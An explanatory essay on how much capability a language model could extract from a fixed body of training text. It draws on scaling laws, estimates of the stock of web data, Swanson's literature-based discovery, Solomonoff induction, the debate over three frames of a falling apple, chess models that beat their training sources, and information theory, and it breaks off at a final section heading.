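# How Much Capability Can a Model Extract from Its Training Data Alone?

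## What does it mean to extract capability from data, and why ask now?

A language model is a computer program that reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, usually a word or part of a word. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) reports about 0.8 words per token in large samples of English. The model stores what it learns in its parameters, often billions of adjustable numbers that start out random. Training runs a passage through the model, compares its probabilities with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more likely. Training a large model repeats this for trillions of tokens.

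Loss measures how well a model predicts text. It is the average surprise over many tokens, normally in text held back from training, so lower is better. The surprise at a token is one bit if the model gave that token a probability of one half, and ten bits if it gave 1 in 1,024.

Developers train a model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large and general body of text. In post-training, developers shape its behaviour with worked examples or with rewards for good answers. Capability is what the finished model can do, such as answer a question, prove a theorem or repair a program. Lower loss tends to go with more capability, but how much more is uncertain. In *First principles on AI scaling*, the blogger dynomight plotted loss against scores on BigBench, a big collection of language tasks, and fitted a curve to three models, but told readers not to trust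 it.

### Stated, implied, extracted

Discussions of how much a model can "get" from its data often conflate three quantities: what the data state, what an ideal reasoner could infer from them, and what usable skill a model gains from them in a real training run.

Suppose a parish register gives Anna Holm's date of birth as 3 May 1871. In a letter held in a different archive, her brother writes that the town bridge opened on the day she turned twelve. Someone who reads both can work out that the bridge opened on 3 May 1883, even though neither document contains that date.

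These data explicitly include the birth date and the remark about the birthday, which together imply the date of the bridge. An ideal reasoner, an imagined learner with unlimited computation that draws every valid inference from its data, would infer that date with the right amount of doubt, since there may have been two Anna Holms and the brother may have misremembered. It would then use the date to infer the earliest possible year for an undated newspaper item that mentions traffic on the bridge, and for the shop that advertises beside it.

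A model trained on both documents may be unable to use even what they state. It may continue either one word for word but be unable to say when the bridge opened. It may answer only when both documents are in its context. Or it may have retained nothing from the letter, which appeared once among trillions of tokens.

Implication covers much more than two-step deductions like this one. Davies (1989), in *The Creation of New Knowledge by Information Retrieval and Classification*, listed five forms that unnoticed knowledge can take in a published literature: an undrawn conclusion from two or more premises, a refutation that sits unread in another field, the combined weight of many weak and independent tests, a solution to an analogous problem, and a correlation that nobody has looked for. The weak tests matter a lot for a learner with spare computation, because forty inconclusive studies may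 together settle a question that none settles alone. Davies also noted that some of the information needed is often missing, and then somebody has to run the experiment or the survey.

It is easy to mistake a limit of training for a limit of the text. The usual culprit is the scaling law, a fitted formula that gives loss as a function of model size and amount of data. DeepMind researchers published the best-known one in 2022, in what people call the Chinchilla paper. With N parameters and D tokens it reads:

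L(N, D) = 1.69 + A/N^α + B/D^β

A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers fitted to their own runs. The term with N is the error from having too small a model, and it vanishes as the model grows. The term with D is the error from having too little text. The 1.69 (about 2.4 bits) is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite text, since nobody can predict the next word of a text perfectly. Because the data term remains however large the model gets, dynomight concluded that no amount of computation on the training set of OpenAI's GPT-3 could have matched PaLM, a later Google model trained on more data.

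That is right if the formula is right, but the formula describes one way of training. Its constants would be different for a method that extracted more from each token. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) presents such methods and estimates that the standard recipe would need about five times as much text to match the best of them. B/D^β therefore depends on both the learner and the text, and does not measure how much an ideal reasoner could learn from the same D tokens.

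### What counts as "training data alone"

Extracting capability from data alone means that the model gets no information beyond a fixed body of text, but any amount of computation on that text is allowed. This includes using larger models, making repeated passes, averaging over many models, and having the model write out long chains of reasoning and then train on them. A proof checker or a compiler is also allowed as long as the text contains its rules, because running it only works out what those rules already entail.

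Extracting capability from training data alone rules out new information from outside, such as a person's ratings of answers, a laboratory measurement, or a page fetched after the dataset was fixed. It also rules out the outputs of a model trained on different data. Those outputs carry information from that model's training data, so a student model trained on them (a practice called distillation) in effect learns from more than its own dataset. Strictly speaking, even an engineer who picks the learning rate adds a little outside information, but most people reasonably ignore this.

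Present frontier models do not meet the condition. *AI in 2030*, a forecast published by the research group Epoch AI in September 2025, describes post-training on specialist data: curated examples for style and tone, and hard problems with solutions that a program can verify, such as software tasks with tests. For the reasoning training of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, Epoch AI cites an estimate of tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems and answers, from which the training process generated trillions of tokens. The human-made data amounts to less than one part in a hundred thousand of a pretraining corpus of ten trillion tokens or more.

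Post-training matters here because people chose its problems as worth solving and supplied the correct answers. When a model trained this way does well on a mathematics test, the score alone doesn't show whether post-training taught it something new or brought out an ability it already had from pretraining, which researchers call elicitation. High scores from frontier models are therefore weak evidence of what the pretraining text alone could have yielded.

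### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

The idea that a literature can contain knowledge nobody has is older than language models. In 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson called this "undiscovered public knowledge" and gave a medical example.

In Raynaud's syndrome, the small blood vessels of the fingers go into spasm in the cold. One set of articles reported that patients' blood tended to be thick and its platelets prone to clumping. Another set, on diet, reported that fish oil made blood thinner and platelets less sticky. The two sets did not cite each other. Swanson read both and proposed that fish oil might help Raynaud's patients, which no one had suggested in print.

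*Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* (Bekhuis, 2006) describes the general procedure. A researcher starts with a disease C and a candidate A, searches the medical database MEDLINE for titles on each, and lists the terms B that occur in both sets. If some articles link A to B and others link B to C, but none link A to C, an expert checks whether the B terms suggest a mechanism. Swanson connected magnesium deficiency to migraine in this way.

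Joining the facts was easier than sifting out irrelevant connections. Most terms that two medical literatures share appear in both simply because both are about medicine. Arrowsmith, the program that Swanson built with Neil Smalheiser to automate the search, needed a handmade list of several thousand words to ignore, and a person still had to judge what was left. This sifting would take an ideal reasoner no effort, but it is most of the work for any real one.

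A trial soon tested Swanson's hypothesis about fish oil. Ralph DiGiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah of Albany Medical College gave 32 patients twelve capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil, without patients or doctors knowing which, and timed how long a finger withstood cold before its circulation stopped. In their full report, *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), the median time in the fish-oil group rose from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes after six weeks. The benefit appeared only in patients with primary Raynaud's, which has no known underlying disease. Among these patients, 5 of 11 on fish oil could no longer be made to have an attack at a later visit, compared with 1 of 9 on olive oil. The report gives p = 0.05 for that comparison, but even a one-sided Fisher's exact test on the same counts gives about 0.12, so the comparison is weak evidence.

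Swanson (1989), in a short journal letter titled *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, took the trial as support for the whole idea. But *The efficacy of complementary and alternative medicine* (2009) pooled randomised trials of alternative treatments for Raynaud's, three of them on essential fatty acids, and found no significant effect for any nutritional supplement. Most of the trials were old and poor, so the question remains largely open. Bekhuis's 2006 statement that clinical researchers had validated much of Swanson's work still seems too generous, at least for fish oil.

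The example still supports a narrower claim than people usually attach to it. The articles of 1986 implied that fish oil was worth testing, but not that it works. An ideal reasoner with the same articles would have raised its estimate of the probability that fish oil works and proposed a trial, but the trial's results were new data.

### Why the question became practical

For most of the history of language models, developers could improve them by collecting more text, so it mattered little in practice how much capability remained unextracted from the text they already had. Now compute is growing much faster than the supply of text. According to Kim and colleagues, the compute used for pretraining grows about fourfold a year, while the text on the web grows about 3% a year. At those rates, developers would have about a thousand times the compute in five years, but only 16% more text.

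The 3% figure is uncertain. It is based on work by Villalobos and colleagues, who had conflicting evidence. Google's index seemed to have stayed about the same size for a decade, while the average page was getting 2 to 4% longer each year. They settled on a range of 0 to 10% a year. Even at 10%, the web would grow by only 61% in five years, so the argument still holds.

The newest estimate, from Epoch AI in 2025, puts the stock of public human-written text between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion tokens. This is in line with older, more detailed work by Villalobos and colleagues, who used estimates of about 250 billion pages in Google's index, 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and 4 bytes per token, and simulated the uncertainty in them. Two other sources provide outside checks. Educating Silicon's *How much LLM training data is there in the limit* (2024) tried to count only good text, and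 *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives a recent size for Common Crawl, the non-profit web archive behind most training sets.

| What the estimate counts | Trillions of tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 (range 100–260) | Villalobos and colleagues |
| Common Crawl, as of 2026 | more than 100 | *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* |
| Pages that search engines index | 510 (range 130–2,100) | Villalobos and colleagues |
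| The whole web, including pages no search engine reaches | 3,100 (range 1,900–5,200) | Villalobos and colleagues |
| High-quality web text | 60–160 | Educating Silicon |
| Public human-written text | 100–1,000 | Epoch AI |

The most often quoted number is the "effective stock" of about 300 trillion tokens that Villalobos and colleagues gave in June 2024. They judged that only 10 to 40% of deduplicated web text is worth training on, then multiplied that portion by up to five because a model can benefit from reading the same text more than once. So the 300 trillion already includes some gain from reusing text. Without that adjustment, the indexed web has roughly 50 to 200 trillion good tokens, close to Educating Silicon's figure.

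Demand for training data is approaching the available stock. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens, though the largest laboratories no longer disclose the figure. Epoch AI finds that training sets have grown 2.7 times a year. At that rate, a set of 30 trillion tokens would reach 300 trillion in a little over two years. Stanford HAI still cites a projection that the stock will run out between 2026 and 2032.

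Meanwhile, less of the new text is written by humans. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, from August 2026, ran an AI-text detector over samples of English-language pages from Common Crawl. In the July 2026 crawl, 10% of all pages showed signs of AI authorship, compared with 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release. Only 10 to 15% of pages carry a publication date, so the 35% figure may not hold for undated pages. Besides making new human text scarcer, this complicates the study of training data alone, because a corpus scraped today contains the outputs of other models, and training on it is partly accidental distillation.

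Researchers disagree about whether the shortage will hold back progress. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) treats data as the main bottleneck already, and notes that repeating a corpus brings diminishing gains after about four passes. Epoch AI expects human text to run short, possibly before 2030, but expects scaling to continue on images and video or on synthetic data, meaning training text that a model or program produces. Video adds observations that the text never contained. Synthetic text from a model that has read only the same corpus adds no new observations, so it can help only to the extent that the corpus implied more than earlier training had extracted.

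## What could a learner do if it drew every valid conclusion from human text?

Some readers can infer more from a text than others, so finding the upper limit requires defining the best possible reader. The standard definition is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It is a method by which a learner with unlimited time and memory predicts the next symbol of any sequence from the symbols so far.

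### Solomonoff induction

The recipe treats every computer program as a hypothesis about what produces the data.

1. Choose a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program, and write all programs for it in binary.
2. Give each program a weight of 2 to the minus its length in bits. A 10-bit program gets 1/1,024, and every further bit halves the weight.
3. Run the programs and discard each one whose output contradicts the data.
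4. To predict, add up the weights of the surviving programs that print a given symbol next, and divide by the weight of all the survivors.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, write the weight behind a string x as

M(x) = Σ 2^−|p|

where the sum runs over all programs p whose output starts with x, and |p| is the length of p. The probability that y follows x is then M(xy)/M(x).

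Suppose the data so far are 0101010101. A 12-bit program that prints 01 forever fits them, and so does a 20-bit program that prints 01 five times and then only ones. A 15-bit program that repeats 011 fails at the third digit. The 12-bit program has 2^8 = 256 times the weight of the 20-bit one, so if these were the only two programs left, the next digit would be 0 with probability 256/257. If the next digit is 1 instead, the learner rules out the 12-bit program but keeps the 20-bit one, however odd, because it rules out only programs that contradict the data.

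Human text is less regular than that, but the method also works on data that is partly random. Leike and Hutter note that you get the same predictor by mixing all probabilistic rules of a very broad computable kind, each weighted by 2^−K. K is the rule's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that specifies it.

The error bound has a short proof. If the true rule has complexity K, the mixture always gives the data at least 2^−K times the probability that the true rule gives them. Taking logarithms shows that the learner's total surprise exceeds that of a predictor who knew the true rule from the start by at most K bits, however long the data run. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives a matching result for sequences without chance. Over an infinite sequence, the probabilities that the learner assigns to wrong symbols sum to at most K times ln 2,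 or about 693 for a rule of 1,000 bits. For sequences that involve chance, Leike and Hutter cite a bound on the number of wrong predictions. If a predictor who knows the true rule makes E errors, the learner makes at most E plus a number that grows only as the square root of E.

These guarantees are very strong by the standards of language models. If the process behind human text took a gigabyte, or 8 billion bits, to specify, the ideal reasoner's average loss over a corpus of 10 trillion tokens would be within 0.0008 bits per token of the best possible. Nobody knows the real K, however, and the bound holds only if the true process is among the reasoner's hypotheses. The bound also covers only the prediction of more text from the same source. A learner can meet it and still be wrong about a question that the text never goes on to answer, because such a question adds nothing to the loss.

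No computer can carry out the recipe. One can run all programs side by side and add 2^−|p| whenever a program p prints x, and the total will rise towards M(x). But nobody can tell how far the total is from M(x), because a program that has printed nothing so far may still print x, however long it has run.

Leike and Hutter also give a short proof that M is incomputable. Suppose a computer could calculate M. Then a fixed program could build a sequence by working out which digit M makes more likely at each step and printing the other one. M would give the first t digits a probability of at most 2^−t, which shrinks towards zero as t grows. But because a fixed program prints the sequence, M must also give those digits a probability that stays above some fixed positive number, which is a contradiction. According to *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal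 Prediction* (2020), Solomonoff showed that any predictor with his error guarantee must be incomputable.

A second difficulty, which may be worse for the present question, is that the length of a program depends on the computer chosen in step 1. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that this choice changes the error bound only by a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two machines. The constant hardly matters with endless data, but it can matter with a finite library, since a translator of 1,000 bits allows two ideal reasoners to start with odds that differ by a factor of up to 2^1000. They will agree on everything for which the library holds plenty of evidence, but may disagree about the rest. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) adds that the usual defences conflict. The defence against the objection about the choice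 of machine is that different choices converge, and the defence against the objection about computability is that computable approximations exist, but these approximations do not always converge.

So "every valid conclusion from human text" has a definite meaning only once we choose a starting measure of simplicity. A long argument about an apple came to center on whether this is a technicality or a serious problem.

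### Three frames of a falling apple

In *That Alien Message* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky told a story about a cleverer human race that receives a signal from the stars at one bit per second. The first message is a grid of about 4.2 million bits, and the next comes ten years later. By the third grid, physicists have worked out most of the physics of the senders' universe, which has five dimensions. Yudkowsky used the story to argue that even Einstein came nowhere near using evidence efficiently. He concluded that a superintelligence with a webcam would invent general relativity and be considering it as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might still favor Newton's mechanics. It might even guess the theory from the first frame if it saw a bent blade of grass.

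Yudkowsky accepted that one bit of data cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability, and that a repetitive message carries no more information than its compressed version. But that limit is generous, and defenders of the claim usually count bits to show it. The equations of general relativity might fit into a kilobyte of code, or about 8,000 bits. The theory would then start with a weight of around 2^−8000, and 8,000 bits of evidence in its favour could make it as probable as all the alternatives combined. A few webcam images hold megabytes of data, which is far more than 8,000 bits.

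titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, replied in 2023 that the frames fit far simpler hypotheses. The ground may exert a constant force on everything. The camera may be on board a spaceship that accelerates steadily. To explain the fall by masses that attract each other, the learner has to suppose an object out of shot that is some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture. Two apples falling side by side even look like evidence against universal attraction, since they do not visibly approach each other.

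On that last point, titotal's arithmetic is off by a factor of ten, but the error doesn't affect the conclusion. Two apples of 0.1 kg, half a metre apart, attract each other with about 2.7 × 10^−12 newtons. This force accelerates each apple at 2.7 × 10^−11 metres per second squared, so each moves about a nanometre in ten seconds. By titotal's estimate, a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with 0.02 newtons, billions of times more.

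The bit count goes wrong because it measures the information in the picture rather than how much the rival theories' predictions about the picture differ. At the Earth's surface, general relativity's corrections to Newton are of order gr/c², or about 7 parts in 10 billion, where g is the acceleration of falling bodies, r the radius of the Earth and c the speed of light. If the camera takes 30 frames a second, an apple released from rest falls 2.2 centimetres between the first and third frames. The correction shifts it by about 15 trillionths of a metre, which is less than the radius of a hydrogen atom and, if each pixel covers 2 millimetres, less than a hundred-millionth of a pixel.

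Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds between two theories by the ratio of the probabilities that they give to the data. Even if software could place the apple to within a tenth of a pixel, that ratio would typically differ from 1 by about one part in ten million. Even this overstates the evidence, because the learner does not know g beforehand, and a Newtonian world with very slightly stronger gravity would match the frames just as well. The frames therefore leave the odds between the two theories practically unchanged. General relativity implies a similar limit for the spaceship, because in a small enough room no experiment with falling objects can distinguish gravity from a steady acceleration.

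Yudkowsky's claim holds if read literally, but it has little to do with the apple, because a Solomonoff learner is already considering every computable theory before the first frame arrives. The claim fails on the stronger reading that titotal attacked, which is that the frames make general relativity probable.

Still, there are good answers to titotal, and the best concern the prior. Einstein's field equations take one short line for a learner that already understands curved geometry, so if it weighs theories by length, it might find them about as simple as Newton's theory. Newton's looks like the natural default to people who learned it first. titotal's defenders can point out that Newtonian gravity takes far less code to simulate. But a simulation can run quickly without the law behind it being short, and Solomonoff's weights depend on program length, not running time. titotal's defenders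 can also reply that electromagnetism and the constancy of the speed of light made curved spacetime look natural to Einstein, and three frames supply neither.

A bolder answer is that the learner should ask what kind of universe contains apples. Apples require chemistry, which requires atoms. Yudkowsky pictured a reasoner that simulates every universe with simple laws and looks for those that contain the observed signal. titotal countered that the apple and the grass in the post were computer graphics, made by programs that don't model relativity. Defenders reply that computer graphics require a world with artists and computers, which makes them a longer explanation than physics alone.

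Who is right depends on the length of the whole program that prints the frames. It has to contain the laws of physics and a way to pick out this camera and this apple from everything those laws produce. The second part could be much longer than the first, in which case a program with cruder physics that needed less code to specify the picture would be shorter overall. Some defenders guess that a megabyte would be enough. Nobody has calculated the length, and it isn't clear that anybody could settle the question, because the answer depends on the choice of universal machine.

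titotal therefore has the better of the argument about three frames. Yudkowsky's wider point, that the limit on what evidence can yield is far above what people get out of it, comes through undamaged.

### What text adds, and what it leaves open

A library is a much better source than a webcam because it records what people found when they built instruments and looked where theories disagree. titotal lists the observations that distinguished general relativity from Newton's theory. Mercury's orbit turns slightly more each century than Newton's laws allow, and starlight that grazes the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds, about a two-thousandth of a degree. (For Mercury, titotal gives 38 arcseconds a century, which is the 1859 estimate; the modern figure is 43.) Establishing the first took centuries of telescope work and the second took an eclipse expedition, but a single sentence can report either.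 Twenty tokens about Mercury do more to decide between the theories than any number of apple videos.

A webcam also could not detect the gravitational pull between small objects. Henry Cavendish measured it in the 1790s with heavy lead balls, a delicate suspended rod and a case to keep out draughts. titotal concluded that the laws of physics came from isolating one variable at a time, and that no intelligence could do this "without the actual experiments". People have already done many of those experiments, and a learner can read about them.

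Reading about an experiment provides weaker evidence than doing it. Authors make mistakes, copy each other and leave failures unpublished, so the ideal reasoner has to model the people who describe the world to infer what the world is like. This is hard for a real learner but not impossible, because errors leave traces. If ten papers repeat a figure with the same misprint, they count as one source. If the small trials of a drug all report success and the large ones do not, other small trials probably failed and went unpublished. A reasoner that tracked all such patterns would know better than any human reviewer which published results to trust.

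A learner that drew every valid conclusion from human text would know most in fields where the text already determines the answer. The rules of chess fit on a page and determine the best move in every position. The axioms of mathematics determine every theorem provable from them. In such fields this learner would need no further data, while any other learner is limited by how much computation it can do.

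Other questions stay open however long the reasoner thinks. Philosophers call this underdetermination. The simplest case is a fact that left no trace. A reasoner can work out when the bridge in Anna Holm's town opened from the letter about it, but nothing written anywhere bears on what she had for breakfast that morning. Yudkowsky also grants that data with no correlation to a quantity carry no information about it.

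More importantly, human text may not settle the results of measurements nobody has made. The 1986 articles, for example, left open the outcome of the fish-oil trial. Models trained only on old text face the same limit when asked for later discoveries.

Another difficulty is inferring causes from correlations. Suppose many surveys find that people who drink more coffee are less likely to have some disease. Coffee may protect them, or the early stages of the disease may put people off coffee, and either would produce the same survey results. A trial that assigns coffee at random would distinguish the two explanations. Human text contains many trials, so the ideal reasoner could often settle such a question from the results of trials on related drinks and diseases. Where it couldn't, it would be right to remain undecided.

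The last case is a set of theories that agree about every experiment so far, such as the main interpretations of quantum mechanics. The data don't favor any of them over the others, so the choice depends only on the prior. Two ideal reasoners whose priors are based on different universal machines may therefore disagree forever, and it would be odd to call either answer a conclusion from human text.

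The ideal reasoner could still work out an enormous amount. It would find every connection of the kind Swanson found by hand, and it would know which experiment would best distinguish between the remaining hypotheses.

### Predicting people and surpassing them

The ideal reasoner is a predictor, and so is a language model that has only been pretrained. This suggests that a model would approach the ideal as it got better at predicting human text. The natural objection is that people wrote the text, so a perfect predictor of it would be exactly as clever as people.

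Those who think of language models as simulators reject that ceiling. In their view, a model that predicts the writing of millions of people learns the rules that produce such writing, and it can run those rules from starting points that no author wrote down. The limit is then the structure behind all the texts together, which may be much richer than the knowledge of the best single author. For example, ten thousand ships' logs together record storms that no captain could have forecast a week ahead. A model that learns from them how weather moves across an ocean will predict the next entry better than one that learns only how captains write.

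In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Yudkowsky argued that predicting text can take more ability than writing it. Suppose the internet contains a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes. Whoever made the list only had to multiply, which is easy, but a model predicting the primes has to factor the product, which can be very hard. Similarly, when a scientific paper describes its method and then its results, the model has to predict results that the researchers themselves did not know in advance. A writer may revise a paragraph for days, but the model has to predict each word in a fixed number of steps. Predicting which mistake a particular person will make at a given point also takes more understanding than making the mistake.

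Yudkowsky's examples are difficult for two different reasons. A product determines its prime factors, so an ideal reasoner would predict the list of factors perfectly, while a real model is limited by computation. The text before an experiment's results may not determine them, and then even an ideal reasoner can only assign probabilities. The same distinction applies to the loss of 1.69 that remains in the Chinchilla formula however far one scales. Some of that loss may come from patterns that the models the formula was fitted to could never learn to use, in which case an ideal reasoner would achieve a lower loss.

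Some commenters objected to Yudkowsky's claim that the model's task is "harder than being an actual human", because it compares a task with a kind of creature. Being human has no maximum score either, since people also face problems that they solve imperfectly. Yudkowsky agreed with a more modest reading, that the training objective keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level. The argument establishes this, but it doesn't establish that any particular model will improve that far, or that the reward for doing so is large. If superhuman inference helps predict only one token in a million, it may have little effect on training.

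### Knowing an answer and giving it

Sceptics argue that training on web text pushes a model towards the distribution of that text, and superhuman experts did not write it. On this view, better prediction brings a model closer to what people would write, including their errors, and past a certain point, fitting the text more closely means reproducing more of its falsehoods.

If a model trained on everything up to 1985 had worked out the connection between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome, it might still not state it. Given the start of a sentence from a medical textbook of that year, "The most promising treatments for Raynaud's are", a perfect predictor would name the treatments doctors recommended at the time, because no 1985 textbook listed fish oil. Dating the textbook 2050 does not help much, because the model has good evidence that such a heading is more likely to come from science fiction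 than from a real future textbook. Training the model to answer questions helps only partly, because it may learn to predict the answers of a well-informed person, who would not know about the connection either.

The argument is sound, but it treats several different kinds of obstacle as one. In the example, the model has already made the inference, and the difficulty is extracting it. This is a limit on elicitation, which can improve. Developers can reward true answers instead of likely ones, or try to read the answer from the model's internal state. Reinforcement learning takes the first approach, to the extent that someone or something can judge the answers.

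Whether the model would have worked out the connection in the first place is a question of capability. The ideal reasoner draws every inference by definition, but a trained model learns only what lowers its loss. If no text up to 1985 depends on a link between fish oil and Raynaud's, training never rewards that link. At most, training can reward the general skill of joining facts from separate documents. That skill improves prediction in many places in a large corpus, as with the letter and the parish register, and a model that has it could join two medical facts when somebody asks it to. How well current models do this is an empirical question that arguments about the limit of prediction can't settle.

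Many explanations can fit the same text, which limits even an ideal learner. Sceptics are right that a model may never recover the one true account of human psychology from what people have written. But this limit comes from the data, so it applies to prediction, question answering and reward training alike.

The people who wrote the web's text were not superhuman, but they recorded the results of processes that none of them could have predicted, in ships' logs, tables of measurements and lists of factored numbers. The sceptics' claim that the web contains no superhuman behaviour to learn from holds for what a model writes when it simply continues a text, but less well for what it had to learn to do so.

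### The chess models that beat their teachers

There is experimental evidence that a predictor can outplay everyone it learned from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models of 50 million parameters on chess games drawn from about a billion played on the website Lichess in the first ten months of 2023. The training games for the three models were limited to players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500, respectively. The models received the games as strings of characters, without the rules or a picture of the board, and forfeited a game if they failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. The researchers rated each model from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three strengths.

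The models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, but only at low temperature. Temperature controls how a model turns its probabilities into a choice. At 1.0, the model picks each move with the probability it assigned to that move, and near zero it nearly always picks the most likely move.

The explanation is a majority vote. Suppose that in some position each player finds the best move 60% of the time and otherwise makes a different mistake from the others. A faithful imitator also finds the best move 60% of the time. But that move is the most common one, so a model that always plays its most probable move finds it every time. Zhang and colleagues proved that faithful imitation can never beat the best of its sources when all of them are equally likely to have produced any given example, because the imitator's score is then the average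 of theirs and cannot exceed the highest.

The gain came mostly from a few positions. By Stockfish's estimate, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.001 raised the first model's chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points per move on average, and by more than 5 points in some positions. This is what one would expect if weak players mostly play sensibly but occasionally make a move that loses the game.

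The method works only if the errors differ. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in the stronger dataset's moves in positions that occurred often, and they suggest that this left less noise for a vote to cancel. A player rated 1000 may resemble a noisy version of one rated 1500, but the same does not hold between 1500 and 2000. Three datasets are too few to be confident about the reason. Zhang and colleagues also caution that removing errors is not evidence of solutions that a human expert could not have found.

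This result bears on the dispute about elicitation because the model is the same at both temperatures. At one setting it plays roughly as well as its sources, and at the other it beats them by hundreds of points. The extra strength was already in its probabilities, but ordinary sampling hid it. The sceptic faces the same problem on a larger scale, though here changing the temperature was enough to solve it.

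In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) separated three ways a model can surpass its sources. They built a web of facts about invented people and places, so that no model could have been trained on them already, and had simulated experts write paragraphs about it. In the first experiment, each expert had 20% of the facts right and was wrong about the rest at random. A model trained on the writing of 100 such experts answered over 80% of questions correctly. Because the errors were random, the wrong answers were spread across many alternatives, so the right answer could be the most common one even when most experts got it wrong.

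People tend to have the same misconceptions, and a majority vote does not correct those. A model can still become more accurate than its sources because people write more about what they know. If a lawyer and a cryptographer are each always right in their own field and always wrong in the other's, and each writes 90% of the pair's text on their own field, a faithful imitator will be right 90% of the time in both fields, while each expert is right in only one. This does not require low-temperature sampling, because the expert is already the more likely source on each topic. In the experiment, each expert knew 1% or 10% of the facts, and the model came close to perfect accuracy when there were enough experts who mostly kept to their own subjects.

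In the third experiment, no single expert knew the answer. One expert might know that B is A's sister, and another that B lives in C, and the model had to say where A's sister lives. Of the three experiments, this one is closest to what an ideal reasoner does, and it had the worst results. The model, which had a billion parameters this time, recalled the single facts almost perfectly and had practised on 80,000 two-step questions that individual experts could answer. On questions that combined facts from two experts, it got 34% right, against 20% for simple shortcuts such as guessing the most common answer of the right type. Rewording the training paragraphs raised this to 37%. Letting the model write out the intermediate step raised it above 60%.

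An ideal reasoner would have scored 100% on these questions, because every answer followed from the training text. Abreu and colleagues add that their scheme leaves out the discovery of new skills.

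## Can computation alone produce knowledge that the data did not contain?

Suppose a program worked out the answers to all of Abreu and colleagues' two-expert questions and added them to the training text. A model trained on the longer text would surely do better, yet according to standard information theory, the added answers contain no new information.

### The classical answer

Claude Shannon's information theory measures information as a fall in uncertainty. Write H(W) for the uncertainty about some fact W, in bits, and H(W|X) for the uncertainty that remains after reading a text X. The difference is the mutual information:

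I(X; W) = H(W) − H(W|X)

The data processing inequality applies to any Y that somebody computes from X without looking at W again:

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

The proof uses the fact that Y came from X. Someone who has X therefore learns nothing more about W from Y, so X and Y together carry exactly I(X; W) of information about W. Y alone can't carry more than X and Y together, so I(Y; W) is at most I(X; W).

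Suppose a drug has an even chance of working, and a trial report on it is right nine times in ten. The report carries about 0.53 bits of information about whether the drug works. A summary of the report, a translation, or a thousand synthetic articles written from it carry at most that much.

A similar result holds for Kolmogorov complexity, which for a string x is the length K(x) of the shortest program that prints it. If f is a computable transformation, then

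K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

To print f(x), one can run the shortest program for x and pass its output to the program for f. The constant c covers the few instructions that join the two programs. If a one-page program turns one page of input into a million pages of output, the output has a complexity of about two pages.

These inequalities seem to rule out several things that work. When a model writes synthetic text, it picks tokens using pseudorandom numbers, which a short program computes from a seed. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this makes the whole process deterministic, so the text adds no information beyond the model and the data it started from. A blog post from January 2026, *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)*, considers all the theorems that a computer can check in the proof language Lean. This enormous collection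 has very low complexity, because a short program can go through every finite string and keep those that Lean accepts. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned superhuman chess by playing against itself, starting from only the rules, which fit into a few hundred bytes.

### A product of two primes

Both inequalities assume a reader with unlimited computing power. For example, 1,022,117 is the product of the primes 1009 and 1013, and of no other pair of whole numbers above 1. The product therefore determines both primes, so in Shannon's terms, printing them beside it adds zero bits of information.

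The product of two primes determines both of them, but a reader can't use them until someone factors the product. If the smaller prime is 1009, dividing by each prime in turn finds it on the 169th attempt. If the primes have 300 digits each, a laptop can multiply them almost instantly, but nobody knows a method that would let an ordinary computer recover them from the product in a useful time. Once someone has factored the product, anyone can check the answer with one multiplication.

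The data processing inequality still holds in this example. It implies that no processing of X lets any reader predict W better, on average, than a reader of X with unlimited computation could. Real readers may fall far short of that limit, and processing X can bring them closer to it.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this into a definition. Choose a set V of predictors that the reader is able to use. H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average surprise at Y that any predictor in V achieves after reading X, and H_V(Y) is the same without X. The V-information is the difference:

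I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

If V, the set of allowed predictors, contains every possible predictor, V-information is the same as Shannon's mutual information. Now let V contain only ordinary language-processing programs, and let X be a message encrypted with RSA, a widely used cipher. X has almost no V-information about the message's subject, but the decrypted text has plenty, so the computation that decrypts X produces usable information.

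Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024), which uses V-information to test datasets, states more carefully that processing makes existing information more usable but creates no new information. The difference is partly one of wording, but the more careful version prevents the mistake of thinking that computation can supply facts missing from the data. For example, decrypting a message can reveal what the sender wrote, but not facts the sender didn't know.

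### No complete list of implications

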